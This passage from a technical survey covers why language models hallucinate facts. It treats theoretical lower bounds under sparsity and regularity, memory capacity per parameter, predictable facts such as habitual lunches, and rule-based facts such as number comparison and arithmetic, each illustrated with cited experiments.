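Guo and Li show that, under log loss, the best policy for a model with limited memory is to give every fact the same high score. The policy also gives that score to a fraction q of falsehoods, and gives zero to the rest. Log loss is −ln x when a fact gets the score x and −ln(1 − x) when a falsehood does. For the same amount of memory, this policy is better than forgetting some facts or giving doubtful claims an intermediate score. It requires log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so the amount of memory per fact alone determines q.

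The reason is that falsehoods far outnumber facts. Suppose the high score is 0.99. A falsehood with that score has a loss of 4.6, but with 10 bits per fact only one falsehood in 1,000 receives it, so the average loss over all falsehoods is 0.0046. If the model instead forgot one fact in 100 and gave it a score of 0.01, the average loss over all facts would rise by about 0.046, ten times as much.

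Middling scores don't help either. If the model gave a score of 0.5 only to falsehoods, lowering that score to zero would reduce the loss without using more memory. So at the optimum, no cut-off can separate the believed falsehoods from the facts.

This result depends on how one counts errors. For plain yes/no decisions, Guo and Li's formula also allows forgetting. With the same 10 bits per paper, a model that forgets a tenth of the true titles accepts about 320 wrong ones per paper instead of 1,000, and one that forgets half accepts fewer than one. Someone who wants a reference might well prefer the model that forgets half, even though it would often answer "I don't know". Log loss favors models that forget less because it averages over a million falsehoods that nobody may ever ask about.

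Guo and Li also weight every fact equally, whereas pretraining weights facts by how often they occur. Using a bit of memory for a paper mentioned 1,000 times in the data lowers the total loss 1,000 times as much as using it for a paper mentioned once. A model with too little memory would therefore learn famous papers first and make fewer errors on papers with more citations, even if its training data contained every paper.

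### The experiments

Guo and Li first trained small transformers from scratch on 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which served as the facts. All other strings of that length, about 1.7 × 10²¹, were falsehoods. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. They gave most falsehoods scores near zero but scored some as high as the facts, as the theorem predicts. The learned scores used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. When Guo and Li gave more weight to errors on facts, the models recognized more facts but also accepted many more falsehoods.

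They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 facts at a time. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit numbers, and in others the ISBNs of real books, with false ISBNs that used the same publisher prefixes. Across 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for the real ISBNs.

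These experiments support the theory in the setting it describes, where a model scores claims and learns from labeled falsehoods. Pretraining includes no labeled falsehoods, and a chatbot writes references instead of scoring them. The experiments therefore show that confident errors arise when a model has too little memory, but not how much of what chatbots make up comes from that shortage.

### How much a parameter can hold

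Estimates of capacity vary with the method. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and reported in *How much do language models memorize?* that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates 0.78 bits per parameter from random labels. The fine-tuned Qwen model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, because the fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

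If the first three figures hold for large models, a model with 100 billion parameters could store between 78 and 360 billion bits. At 20 bits each, the titles of 200 million papers would take 4 billion bits, or 1% to 5% of that capacity. Authors, journals and page numbers would need several times more, but capacity alone does not seem to prevent a model from remembering references well.

The effective capacity is probably much smaller. Guo and Li argue that a model learns general patterns first, because these lower the loss most, and stores isolated facts in whatever capacity remains. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time on people who appeared four times in the training data, and one with 7.2 million was wrong about nearly all of them. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger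 model had room for more than 1,000 bits per profile, so its errors evidently came more from too little exposure than from too little space. A fact that appears a few times can therefore leave little trace in the model, even though it isn't counted as a singleton.

Model size seems to matter in practice. When Topaz and colleagues tested models of several sizes from the same developer, the smallest always named the fewest real papers. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of responses with a real paper and a working identifier rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. Larger models often differ in their training too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

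### What a database changes

When a model invents a paper's title, the right one may have appeared several times in its training data and been only partly retained. Kalai and Vempala therefore suggest that a model consult a database of facts while it writes, and they note that this can help even if the database contains only facts from the training data. Such a database could supply the correct title, though not a stranger's birthday that never appeared in the training data. In Guo and Li's terms, the facts no longer have to fit into the model's parameters.

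The difference also affects when a model can abstain. A model with a perfect memory could answer "I don't know" to every question whose answer it had not seen, but one with a compressed memory cannot distinguish some titles it has never seen from ones it has. Models' internal states do contain rough information about how well known a paper is. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Zhong and colleagues could predict 61% of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts from the model's internal state just before it answered. This information could help determine when a model should look a paper up.

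Lookup works well against invented citations when the model uses it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from records in the prompt, and on average at most 1.4% of each model's citations fell outside those records. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, 13 proprietary models and two from DeepSeek almost never cited nonexistent provisions when they had a search tool. Models that rarely or never called the tool continued to invent provisions, and 19% of the sections Qwen3-8B cited did not exist.

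A search can also return the wrong record or nothing useful. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer. Kalai and colleagues add that when grading gives no credit for "I don't know", a model whose search has failed still gains by guessing.

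## What someone ate for lunch: a fact that is partly predictable

A model has no basis for guessing a stranger's birthday, but much of what people do follows habits. Kalai and Vempala give the example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of its good reviews. They call this a 5W fact because it states who ate what, when, where and why. Someone who has watched Wilkins order tuna every Tuesday for a year could make a good guess about next Tuesday's lunch.

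The 2025 theorem on birthdays assumes uniform, independent answers, which rules out such guesses. The 2024 theorem allows some predictability and measures it with a number, r.

### Sparsity and regularity

The 2024 theorem needs the plausible falsehoods, H, to far outnumber the facts, F. This assumption, called sparsity, is

|F| ≤ e^(−s) · |H|

where a larger s means that facts are rarer. Kalai and Vempala use an exponential because each extra detail in a statement multiplies the number of ways to get it wrong.

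The other assumption is regularity. Let U be the set of candidate statements, true and false, that the training data do not contain. The facts are r-regular if, given the data, no statement in U is more than r times as likely to be true as the average statement in U. The theorem also assumes the same limit on how often each unseen statement is expected to occur in text. With r = 1, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With a larger r, some can be less likely than others, or even impossible.

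Das and Srivastava explain why a model cannot avoid hallucinating when both assumptions hold. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of that probability falls on falsehoods, because facts are sparse. If it concentrates it on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones, because the facts are regular.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is then

hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 3r·e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

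Here δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, not the calibration gap of the 2025 theorems. With r = 1 and δ = 0.01, the third term becomes 300·|F|/|H|, as in the simplest version.

### A million possible lunches

Kalai and Vempala describe a simple world in which each person eats one random food at one random place on each date, and all these lunches appear in text equally often. Even here, r is larger than 1. Once Wilkins's tuna sandwich appears in the data, every other lunch for her on that Tuesday becomes impossible, but those lunches stay in U and lower the average probability.

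Suppose there are a million combinations of food and place, and the data leave half of the lunches unreported. For an unreported lunch, each combination has a chance of one in a million. The average over U is only half of that, because about half of its statements concern lunches that the data have already settled. So r is about 2. There are a million falsehoods for each fact, so e^(−s) is about 10⁻⁶, and with a failure probability of 0.01 the third term is

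3 · 2 · 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 0.0006

If there are a million lunches, about 693,000 random reports will cover half of them, and about half of those reports will be singletons. The last term in the bound is then 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 49% of the time. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's rough estimate that if half of all posts about meals occur exactly once, about half of a calibrated model's statements about meals would be false.

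### One predictable eater

Now suppose that one person, Frank, has soup at the same café on 90% of days, and that the data leave some of his lunches unreported. The statement that he had his usual soup on one of those days has a 0.9 chance of being true. That is 1.8 million times the average, so r is 1.8 million and the third term becomes

3 · 1,800,000 · 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 540

The lower bound is then about −540, which gives no information. Accepting a higher failure probability does not help, since the term is above 5 for any failure probability.

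A much weaker habit is enough to make the bound useless. The third term cancels the whole singleton rate of 0.5 once r reaches about 1,700, which happens if a single unreported lunch has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being guessed. Most people probably have a favorite lunch that is likelier than that.

The bound is this fragile because the proof's only limit on how often a model states unseen truths is the chance that the likeliest unseen statement is true. If everyone eats at random, that chance is one in a million. With Frank in the data, a model that wrote only about his usual soup would be right 90% of the time.

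No calibrated model would do that, because Frank accounts for only a tiny share of the text. If 100 of the million lunches are his, predicting them perfectly could lower a calibrated model's error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But the proof does not use calibration at this step, so the guarantee is lost for everyone if even one person is predictable.

### Leaving predictable facts out

Kalai and Vempala's remedy is to apply the theorem only to a large set of arbitrary facts, leaving out people who eat the same lunch at the same place every day. Documents about Frank then count as containing no relevant fact. This removes at most 100 singletons from 693,000 examples and brings r back to about 2, so the bound is again about 49%. The bound is still a lower limit on all hallucinations, since errors about Frank can only add to the total.

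Part of this result follows almost directly from the assumption, because once we remove every fact that a model could guess, it will guess the rest wrong. But the step that Das and Srivastava call innovation does not depend on regularity. When there is missing mass, a calibrated model must go beyond its training data, however predictable the unseen statements are. Regularity matters only for the conclusion that most of what the model adds is false.

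Regularity is the claim that even an ideal reasoner could not pick out likely truths among the unseen statements. It is a claim about the world and the data, and is not defined by what models get wrong. It could turn out to be false, for example if someone found a pattern in the lunches.

In practice, it is hard to know which facts are arbitrary. The singleton rate does not help, because it counts any fact that appears once in the data, whether that fact is someone's lunch or a comparison of two large numbers. A method that predicts unseen facts too well would disprove regularity, but failing to find such a method does not prove regularity.

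Das and Srivastava also tested customer reviews, where a new text can easily be valid. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed still closely followed the share that were not in the training data. However, these models produce a lot of gibberish, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

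### One bound for each type of fact

A corpus contains many types of facts, and Kalai and Vempala prove a corollary that gives each type its own bound. If there are k types, each with r = 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ all of the following hold at once:

hallucination rate for type i ≥ srᵢ − miscalibrationᵢ − 3k·e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6k/δ)/n)

The proof assigns each of the k types a failure probability of δ/k, so the third term grows in proportion to k while the last term barely changes. With ten types, a million falsehoods per fact, a million documents and δ = 0.01, the third term is 0.003 and the last is 0.007.

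This corollary is weak for rare types of fact because its rates are shares of all documents and all output. Suppose lunches appear in 2% of documents and half of those are singletons, so srᵢ = 0.01. With a million documents, the two terms cancel the 0.01, so the corollary gives no useful bound. With a hundred million, a calibrated model must make false statements about lunches in at least 0.6% of its output, or nearly a third of what it writes about lunches.

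Treating habitual eaters as a separate type would not give a useful bound for them, because the facts within each type must still be regular.

Kalai and Vempala also warn that facts can overlap. If the data include the fact that Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has certainly eaten at Salumeria. If that second statement appears in no document, it is unseen but certain to be true. Including it in the lunch example would raise r to about two million, which is even worse than including Frank. The chosen set therefore has to exclude statements that follow from others.

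### Mild patterns

Kalai and Vempala add that regularity may fail for facts with "a mild systematic component". Personal details often have one, because a person's name carries information about them. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) cites Sebo's evaluation of NamSor, a commercial tool that infers people's origins from their names. NamSor got the nationality wrong in 19.5% of cases and the continent wrong in 12.6%.

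Age is harder to infer. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models estimated the ages of 263 users of the social network X from only their usernames and display names. The models chose the right age group 35% of the time and were within one group 77% of the time, with an average error of about 10 years.

The effect of such a clue on the bound depends on the number of alternatives. Over a range of 80 years, there are 29,200 possible full dates of birth. If half of the facts are again unseen, r = 2 and the failure probability is 0.01, the third term is 0.02. If some names narrow the range to 10 years, the remaining dates become eight times as likely, which raises r to 16 and the term to 0.16. For lunches with a million alternatives, the same rise in r would bring the term only to 0.005. A name is almost no help in predicting the day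 and month, so birthdays without the year are much closer to regular.

### Degrees of predictability

A single likely statement can make the 2024 bound disappear, but a model's actual errors should decline gradually as facts become more predictable. Suppose the answer to a question is not in the data, but the data give the possible answers probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model assigns exactly these probabilities.

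If the model then draws its answer at random from them, it gives answer i with probability qᵢ, and that answer is right with probability qᵢ. Its chance of error is therefore

1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

If a model samples its answer from the correct probabilities, its chance of error is 364/365 for a uniformly distributed date. For a lunch with one option at probability 0.9 and ten at 0.01 each, it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.001, or about 0.19. This is an illustration rather than a theorem, because a real model may not have learned the right probabilities.

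The next table applies the formula to a person with one usual lunch and a million unlikely alternatives. It also shows the error rate of a model that always names the usual lunch.

| Chance of the usual lunch | Error when drawing from the true odds | Error when always naming the usual lunch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |

When someone almost always eats the same lunch, a model that samples from the true probabilities makes nearly twice as many errors as one that always names the most likely lunch. Sampling reproduces the variety of real text, so the model sometimes names an unusual lunch, which is almost never what the person ate that day.

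The general inequality of 2025, which does not assume regularity, also weakens gradually. In Frank's case, only his usual soup is above the cut-off, so the classifier rejects 10% of true lunches and accepts almost no false ones. It is wrong on 5% of the test, and a model with no calibration gap must err at least 10% of the time. A model that always names the soup also errs 10% of the time, but its calibration gap of 0.1 reduces the lower bound to zero.

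We can combine this with the singleton rate. Suppose that half of a calibrated model's output concerns lunches missing from the data, and that half of those lunches belong to people as predictable as Frank. The lunches of random eaters produce errors in 25% of the output. The lunches of habitual eaters make up another 25%, and the model gets 19% of those wrong, which adds about 5%. The total error rate is about 30%, instead of the 50% it would be if everyone ate at random.

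Uzunoglu and colleagues prove related bounds on how often a model states unseen truths. The usual lunches of habitual eaters would form what their theory calls the "frontier" of plausible candidates, each true with a probability between α and β. Apart from miscalibration and sampling error, unseen truths make up at least α·(1 − ρ)·sr and at most β·sr of the output, where ρ is the share of the model's probability on unseen statements that falls outside the frontier. In the example above, α = β = 0.9, ρ = 0.55 and sr = 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.20, which equals the share of the output that is invented but true.

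They also tested how clues affect guesses about new materials. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to propose a material's chemical formula, and counted a success if any of 16 attempts was exactly right. The model succeeded in 13.9% of cases when it was given only the elements in the material. A fuller description, with the crystal structure and properties such as stability, doubled this to 27.8%. When the model was also given a complete chain of reasoning, written by another model that had been given the answer, it succeeded in 97.3% of cases. The average number of different formulas among the 16 attempts fell from 13.7 with the least information to 1.4 with the most.

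### Confident errors

Partial predictability makes the remaining errors harder to detect. Two guesses at an unknown birthday almost always differ, so asking twice exposes them. But two answers about Frank's lunch, sampled from the true probabilities, agree 81% of the time, and one in ten of the agreed answers is wrong. If the model abstains whenever its two answers differ, its wrong answers fall from 19% of the questions to 8%. Asking more than twice does not make the answers it gives more accurate, because it keeps answering "soup" whether or not Frank had soup that day.

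*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with 20,000 invented people. Each profile had six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, so ρ here measures how strong a clue the surname is. Otherwise the researchers chose the attribute at random. They trained small models on half of the people and tested several ways to detect hallucinations, such as measuring the model's uncertainty or examining its internal state. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9.

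They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often and recalled less about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

The refusal rate, however, doesn't measure whether a model's guess would have been right. If the unfamiliar people follow the same pattern as the others, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. Whether a model should refuse in that case depends on how harmful an error would be.

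Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models by asking GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each SimpleQA question ten times. They measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models reported more confidence and repeated their answers more consistently, even when they were wrong. In the two smaller open models, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the most strongly associated names. These associations are only a rough substitute for ρ, since they may also reflect how much a model knows about a topic.

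Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem about kernel regression, a simpler method of learning from examples. They assume that labels follow a pattern 99% of the time in some regions of the data and are random in the others. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits all its training examples and still generalizes well will be about as confident on unseen cases in the patterned regions as the pattern warrants. The paper treats this as a failure of detection, because confidence no longer separates what the model memorized from what it inferred. The high confidence is still justified, since 99% of those inferences are correct, but it can't be used to identify the 1% that are wrong.

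## Which of two numbers is larger: a fact that follows from a rule

Probably nobody had ever written down that 17 is less than 124,398 before Kalai and Vempala used it as an example. A model that generates this inequality goes beyond its training data, just as it does when it makes up a book title, but only the inequality is safe to generate. People know that they can "manufacture" true inequalities but not book titles, and Kalai and Vempala suppose that this knowledge keeps people from inventing titles.

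Frank's usual soup was a good guess about an unseen lunch, but a rule of arithmetic can make an unseen fact certain, and the 2024 bound is then uninformative. For example, each sum of two numbers below a million has one right answer and about two million wrong ones, so facts are sparse, as the theorem requires. But to anyone who knows the rule, an unseen correct sum is certain to be true, which makes it about two million times as likely as the average unseen candidate. This ratio is r in the bound. With a failure probability of 0.01, the third term is then 300, which puts the lower limit on hallucination far below zero.

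A second reason the bounds do not apply to comparisons is that false comparisons do not outnumber true ones. Each true statement of the form "a is less than b" has exactly one false counterpart, in which the numbers are swapped.

These calculations show only that the theorem gives no lower bound on errors. Learning theory addresses the separate question of whether a model can get unseen cases right.

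### Learning a rule from a few thousand examples

Suppose a learner knows that the right rule belongs to a finite family H, which contains |H| rules. (In the 2024 bound, H stood for the set of falsehoods.) The learner sees n random examples with their correct answers, then adopts any rule that agrees with all of them.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all n of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, which here is the allowed probability of failure, it is enough to have

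n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

A family of 2^100 rules is large enough to include one for every possible string of 100 bits. The two logarithms are then 69.3 and 4.6 for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, so (69.3 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 7,400, examples suffice. There are 10^12 ordered pairs of numbers below a million, so the learner sees about one pair in 135 million.

The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so 7,400 examples would still be enough if the numbers went up to a billion, as long as the family of rules was no larger. Longer rules need more examples, but only in proportion to their length, so a family with 200-bit descriptions needs about twice as many.

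### All singletons, few errors

With 7,400 random draws from 10^12 pairs, the chance that any pair comes up twice is about 1 in 37,000. Every training example is therefore almost certainly a singleton, so the singleton rate is 100% and the missing mass is effectively 100% too.

If the answers were arbitrary, a learner could do no better than chance on nearly every new pair. Because the answers follow a rule from the family, the learner gets at most 1% wrong. A high singleton rate leads to errors only if the facts missing from the data do not follow from the facts in it.

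The same formula shows why this fails for birthdays. A family that can assign any of 365 dates to each of a million people has 365^1,000,000 members. The natural logarithm of that number is 5.9 million, so the formula gives 590 million examples for an error of 1%. A learner would usually need fewer. If all the people are equally likely to come up, 4.6 million examples cover 99% of them. But both figures grow in proportion to the number of people, because the only way to learn a birthday is to see it.

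### VC dimension

We cannot use the logarithm of the number of rules when a family is infinite, as most families with adjustable numbers are. For these families, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

There are infinitely many rules of the form "the number is larger than t", one for each threshold t. Some of them answer "yes" for any given number and others answer "no", but none answers "yes" for a smaller number and "no" for a larger one, so the VC dimension is only 1. To compare two numbers a and b, we can use rules that answer "yes" when w₁·a + w₂·b is positive. This family has VC dimension 2, and it contains the right rule for "a is larger than b", with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

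For a finite family, the VC dimension is at most log₂|H|, so for the 2^100 rules above it is at most 100. Arbitrary facts lie at the opposite extreme, with a dimension of a million for the birthdays of a million people, and Kalai and colleagues treat them as a special case of high VC dimension. If the dimension is d, the number of examples that suffice is at most proportional to

(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

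The number of examples in the data's domain is again absent from the formula.

### Why true examples are not enough

The learner in these results is given answers labelled right or wrong, whereas error-free pretraining text contains only true statements. This makes no difference for comparisons, because a text that gives 17 as the smaller of two numbers also rules out the reverse. For other kinds of statement, it can determine whether the learner succeeds. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) proved in *No Free Lunch* that a learner can fail even if all its training data are true and it has only two models to choose from, one of which never hallucinates.

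The proof represents statements as points between 0 and 1. One model generates random points from the left half, and the other from the right half. In the first of two possible worlds, every point in the left half is true, while the right half has a huge number of true points scattered among false ones. The training data come equally from the true points of both halves. The second world is the mirror image of the first.

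In the first world, the left-hand model is always right, and the right-hand model is always wrong because a random point has no chance of landing exactly on a scattered one. The learner could tell which world it is in if a scattered point appeared twice in the data. But the number of scattered points is far larger than the square of the number of examples, so a repeat is unlikely, and without one the data look the same in both worlds. Whatever method the learner uses, it picks the wrong model with probability greater than one third in at least one of the worlds.

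Wu and colleagues then show that it would help the learner to know that the set of true statements belongs to a family with finite VC dimension. Suppose the learner knows this and may produce any distribution instead of choosing from a fixed list. It keeps every set in the family that contains all the training data. It then picks the most informative distribution among those that place at most a share ε of their probability outside each remaining set. One measure of information is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which rules out a model that only repeats that data.

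With enough examples, in the proportion given above, the resulting model hallucinates at a rate below ε and is at least as informative as the source of the data. Wu and colleagues also prove that for some families every method needs at least a constant times d/ε examples. They add that their procedure is not computationally efficient, so it proves that such learning is possible but does not provide a practical way to train a model.

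A high VC dimension does not always prevent this kind of learning. In one of their examples, a large group of statements is true under every candidate, and only a few others are in dispute. A model that generates only from the large group makes no errors and still produces many new statements. Similarly, a model could generate inequalities without error even if it knew no one's birthday.

### What the guarantee leaves out

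A trained model can still make errors when there is no statistical reason for them. The formula assumes that the right rule is in the family, has no exceptions and does not take too long to apply. These assumptions all hold for comparing numbers, but two other things can still go wrong.

The family of rules may be too large for the formula to explain how a model learns the comparison. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings. If we count each setting as a rule, the formula gives 7.8 trillion as a sufficient number of examples for an error of 1%, nearly eight times the number of pairs below a million. A model may learn from far fewer, since that number is sufficient but not necessary, but the explanation then has to come from how training chooses among the settings.

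The examples may also be too narrow. The 1% error target is an average over pairs like those in the training data. Among random pairs of numbers below a million, only about 0.02% include a number below 100. A rule that got all of these wrong, including the pair 17 and 124,398, would still meet the target easily. So would a rule that failed whenever the two numbers differed by less than about 5,000. The guarantee doesn't cover numbers above a million.

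Wu and colleagues give a starker example of narrow data. Two candidate sets of truths contain 100 statements each and share only one, which is the only statement the training text repeats. A learner must choose between two models, one for each set, that generate statements at random from their set. The training text gives it no basis for choosing, so in the worst case it chooses wrongly at least half the time. When it does, 99% of what its model generates is false.

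### How a model compares two numbers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that small open models always picked the larger of two numbers correctly when both were in the same notation.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, finds the larger of two numbers, using 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. As the model reads a pair, it represents the size of each number along its own direction in the model's internal state. One component copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations. Each pair is then a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the points where the first number is larger from those where the second is. This is much like the family of rules with VC dimension 2.

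However, rather than applying a single rule to the whole plane, the model has some neurons (the network's simple units) that compare the numbers only within certain ranges, and later neurons that combine the results. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons that do the comparing. They also showed that the model computes the position of the larger number (first or second), not its value. When they copied the relevant internal activity from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the larger number had come first in the other pair.

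Yuchi and colleagues found the limits of this ability by mixing notations in questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50% and 70% of these questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 got 94%. Two of the open models almost always named the second number regardless of the values, apparently because they were imitating the single worked example in the prompt.

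The open models had the necessary information. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answer from each model's internal state, and it was right 93% to 99% of the time. Fine-tuning on mixed-notation questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, or to 95% when the training also rewarded a clear internal representation of the comparison. The models could therefore express the rule and learn it from examples, but they had not learned to use it for this form of question in their original training.

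### How models add

Addition is a harder test because a model could, in principle, store a table of sums or learn the method that children use, working from right to left and carrying. According to the survey of earlier research in *Semantic Deception* (2025), some studies support memorization and others generalization.

Memorization is plausible only for small numbers. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 takes about five million bits, which even a small model has room for. Current models add five-digit numbers easily, according to *Semantic Deception*, but a table of those sums would need 4 billion entries and about 70 billion bits, even if it listed each pair only once. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would fill about a fifth of the capacity of a model with 100 billion parameters. The training text would also have to contain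 all 4 billion sums.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic using something between a table and an algorithm. They tested four open models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mostly with numbers up to 1,000. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they traced 96% of the performance to a small part of the network. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers.

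Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it is in a certain interval. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raise the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic method assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

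To check that the heuristics matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several heuristics contribute to each answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage of training where it could do arithmetic well, so they did not replace another method.

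When the 8-billion-parameter model got a problem wrong, it had more matching neurons than when it got one right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. The errors were therefore not caused by a lack of relevant heuristics. The models studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time.

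In learning theory, a bag of heuristics is an acceptable rule if it gives few wrong answers on problems like those in training, because the guarantee concerns only the answers, not the method. But heuristics that cover particular ranges give no reason to expect right answers outside those ranges, whereas the schoolbook method works for numbers of any length.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, the last digit of each number was easy to read from the model's internal state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Additional training on such features made the sum's last digit easy to read too. Accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in training. Longer problems require a model both to represent longer numbers and to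 extend the procedure to them, so either could have caused the failure.

All of these experiments used open models that answered directly. A model that writes out each step or uses a calculator does not need its neurons to produce the whole answer at once.

### Which documents and weights arithmetic depends on

If a model looks up its answers to arithmetic problems, those answers should depend on the training documents that contain them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to the probability of each response.

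For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample containing the answer to one of the steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, but those documents had little influence.

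The influential documents showed how to solve such problems. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that gave the formula or implemented it in code ranked among the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, while factual questions mostly lacked this overlap. One would expect this pattern if a rule learned from some examples carries over to the rest.

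The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so they may have missed a rare document with the exact answer. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about why models fail.

The results of an experiment on a model's weights are less clear-cut. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how sharply a model's average loss changes when its weights change in a given direction. The average loss is sensitive to a direction that many different inputs depend on, but hardly changes if the direction serves only a few memorized passages. They removed the directions with less effect on the loss from three layers of the open model OLMo-2 7B and tested what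 the model could still do.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit impaired arithmetic more than the recall of facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. On a broader test, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

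Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that it may calculate with specialized weights that few other tasks use. The second explanation would fit the narrow heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, and it would explain how arithmetic can follow a general rule yet be as fragile as a stored fact. Among the facts, frequency made a large difference. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%.

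### Which statements a model can safely make up

Kalai and Vempala ask whether a model can tell the two kinds of unseen statement apart, so that it generates inequalities freely but does not make up titles. They see this as a possible step towards making a calibrated model factual. They think models may be able to do it, since other research had found signs inside models that they are hallucinating.

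Later work has found a related distinction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, who argued that a single direction in a model's internal state governs the balance between reasoning and memorization, and accepts that such a direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for factual recall. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes it as an open problem whether the two abilities use separate mechanisms.

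Even a reliable signal of this kind might not answer Kalai and Vempala's question. In Merullo and colleagues' results, arithmetic is closer to recall than to logic, so a signal that separates memory from reasoning could group sums with book titles. A signal can also exist without affecting what the model writes, as when the models in Yuchi and colleagues' study represented the right comparison internally but gave the wrong answer.

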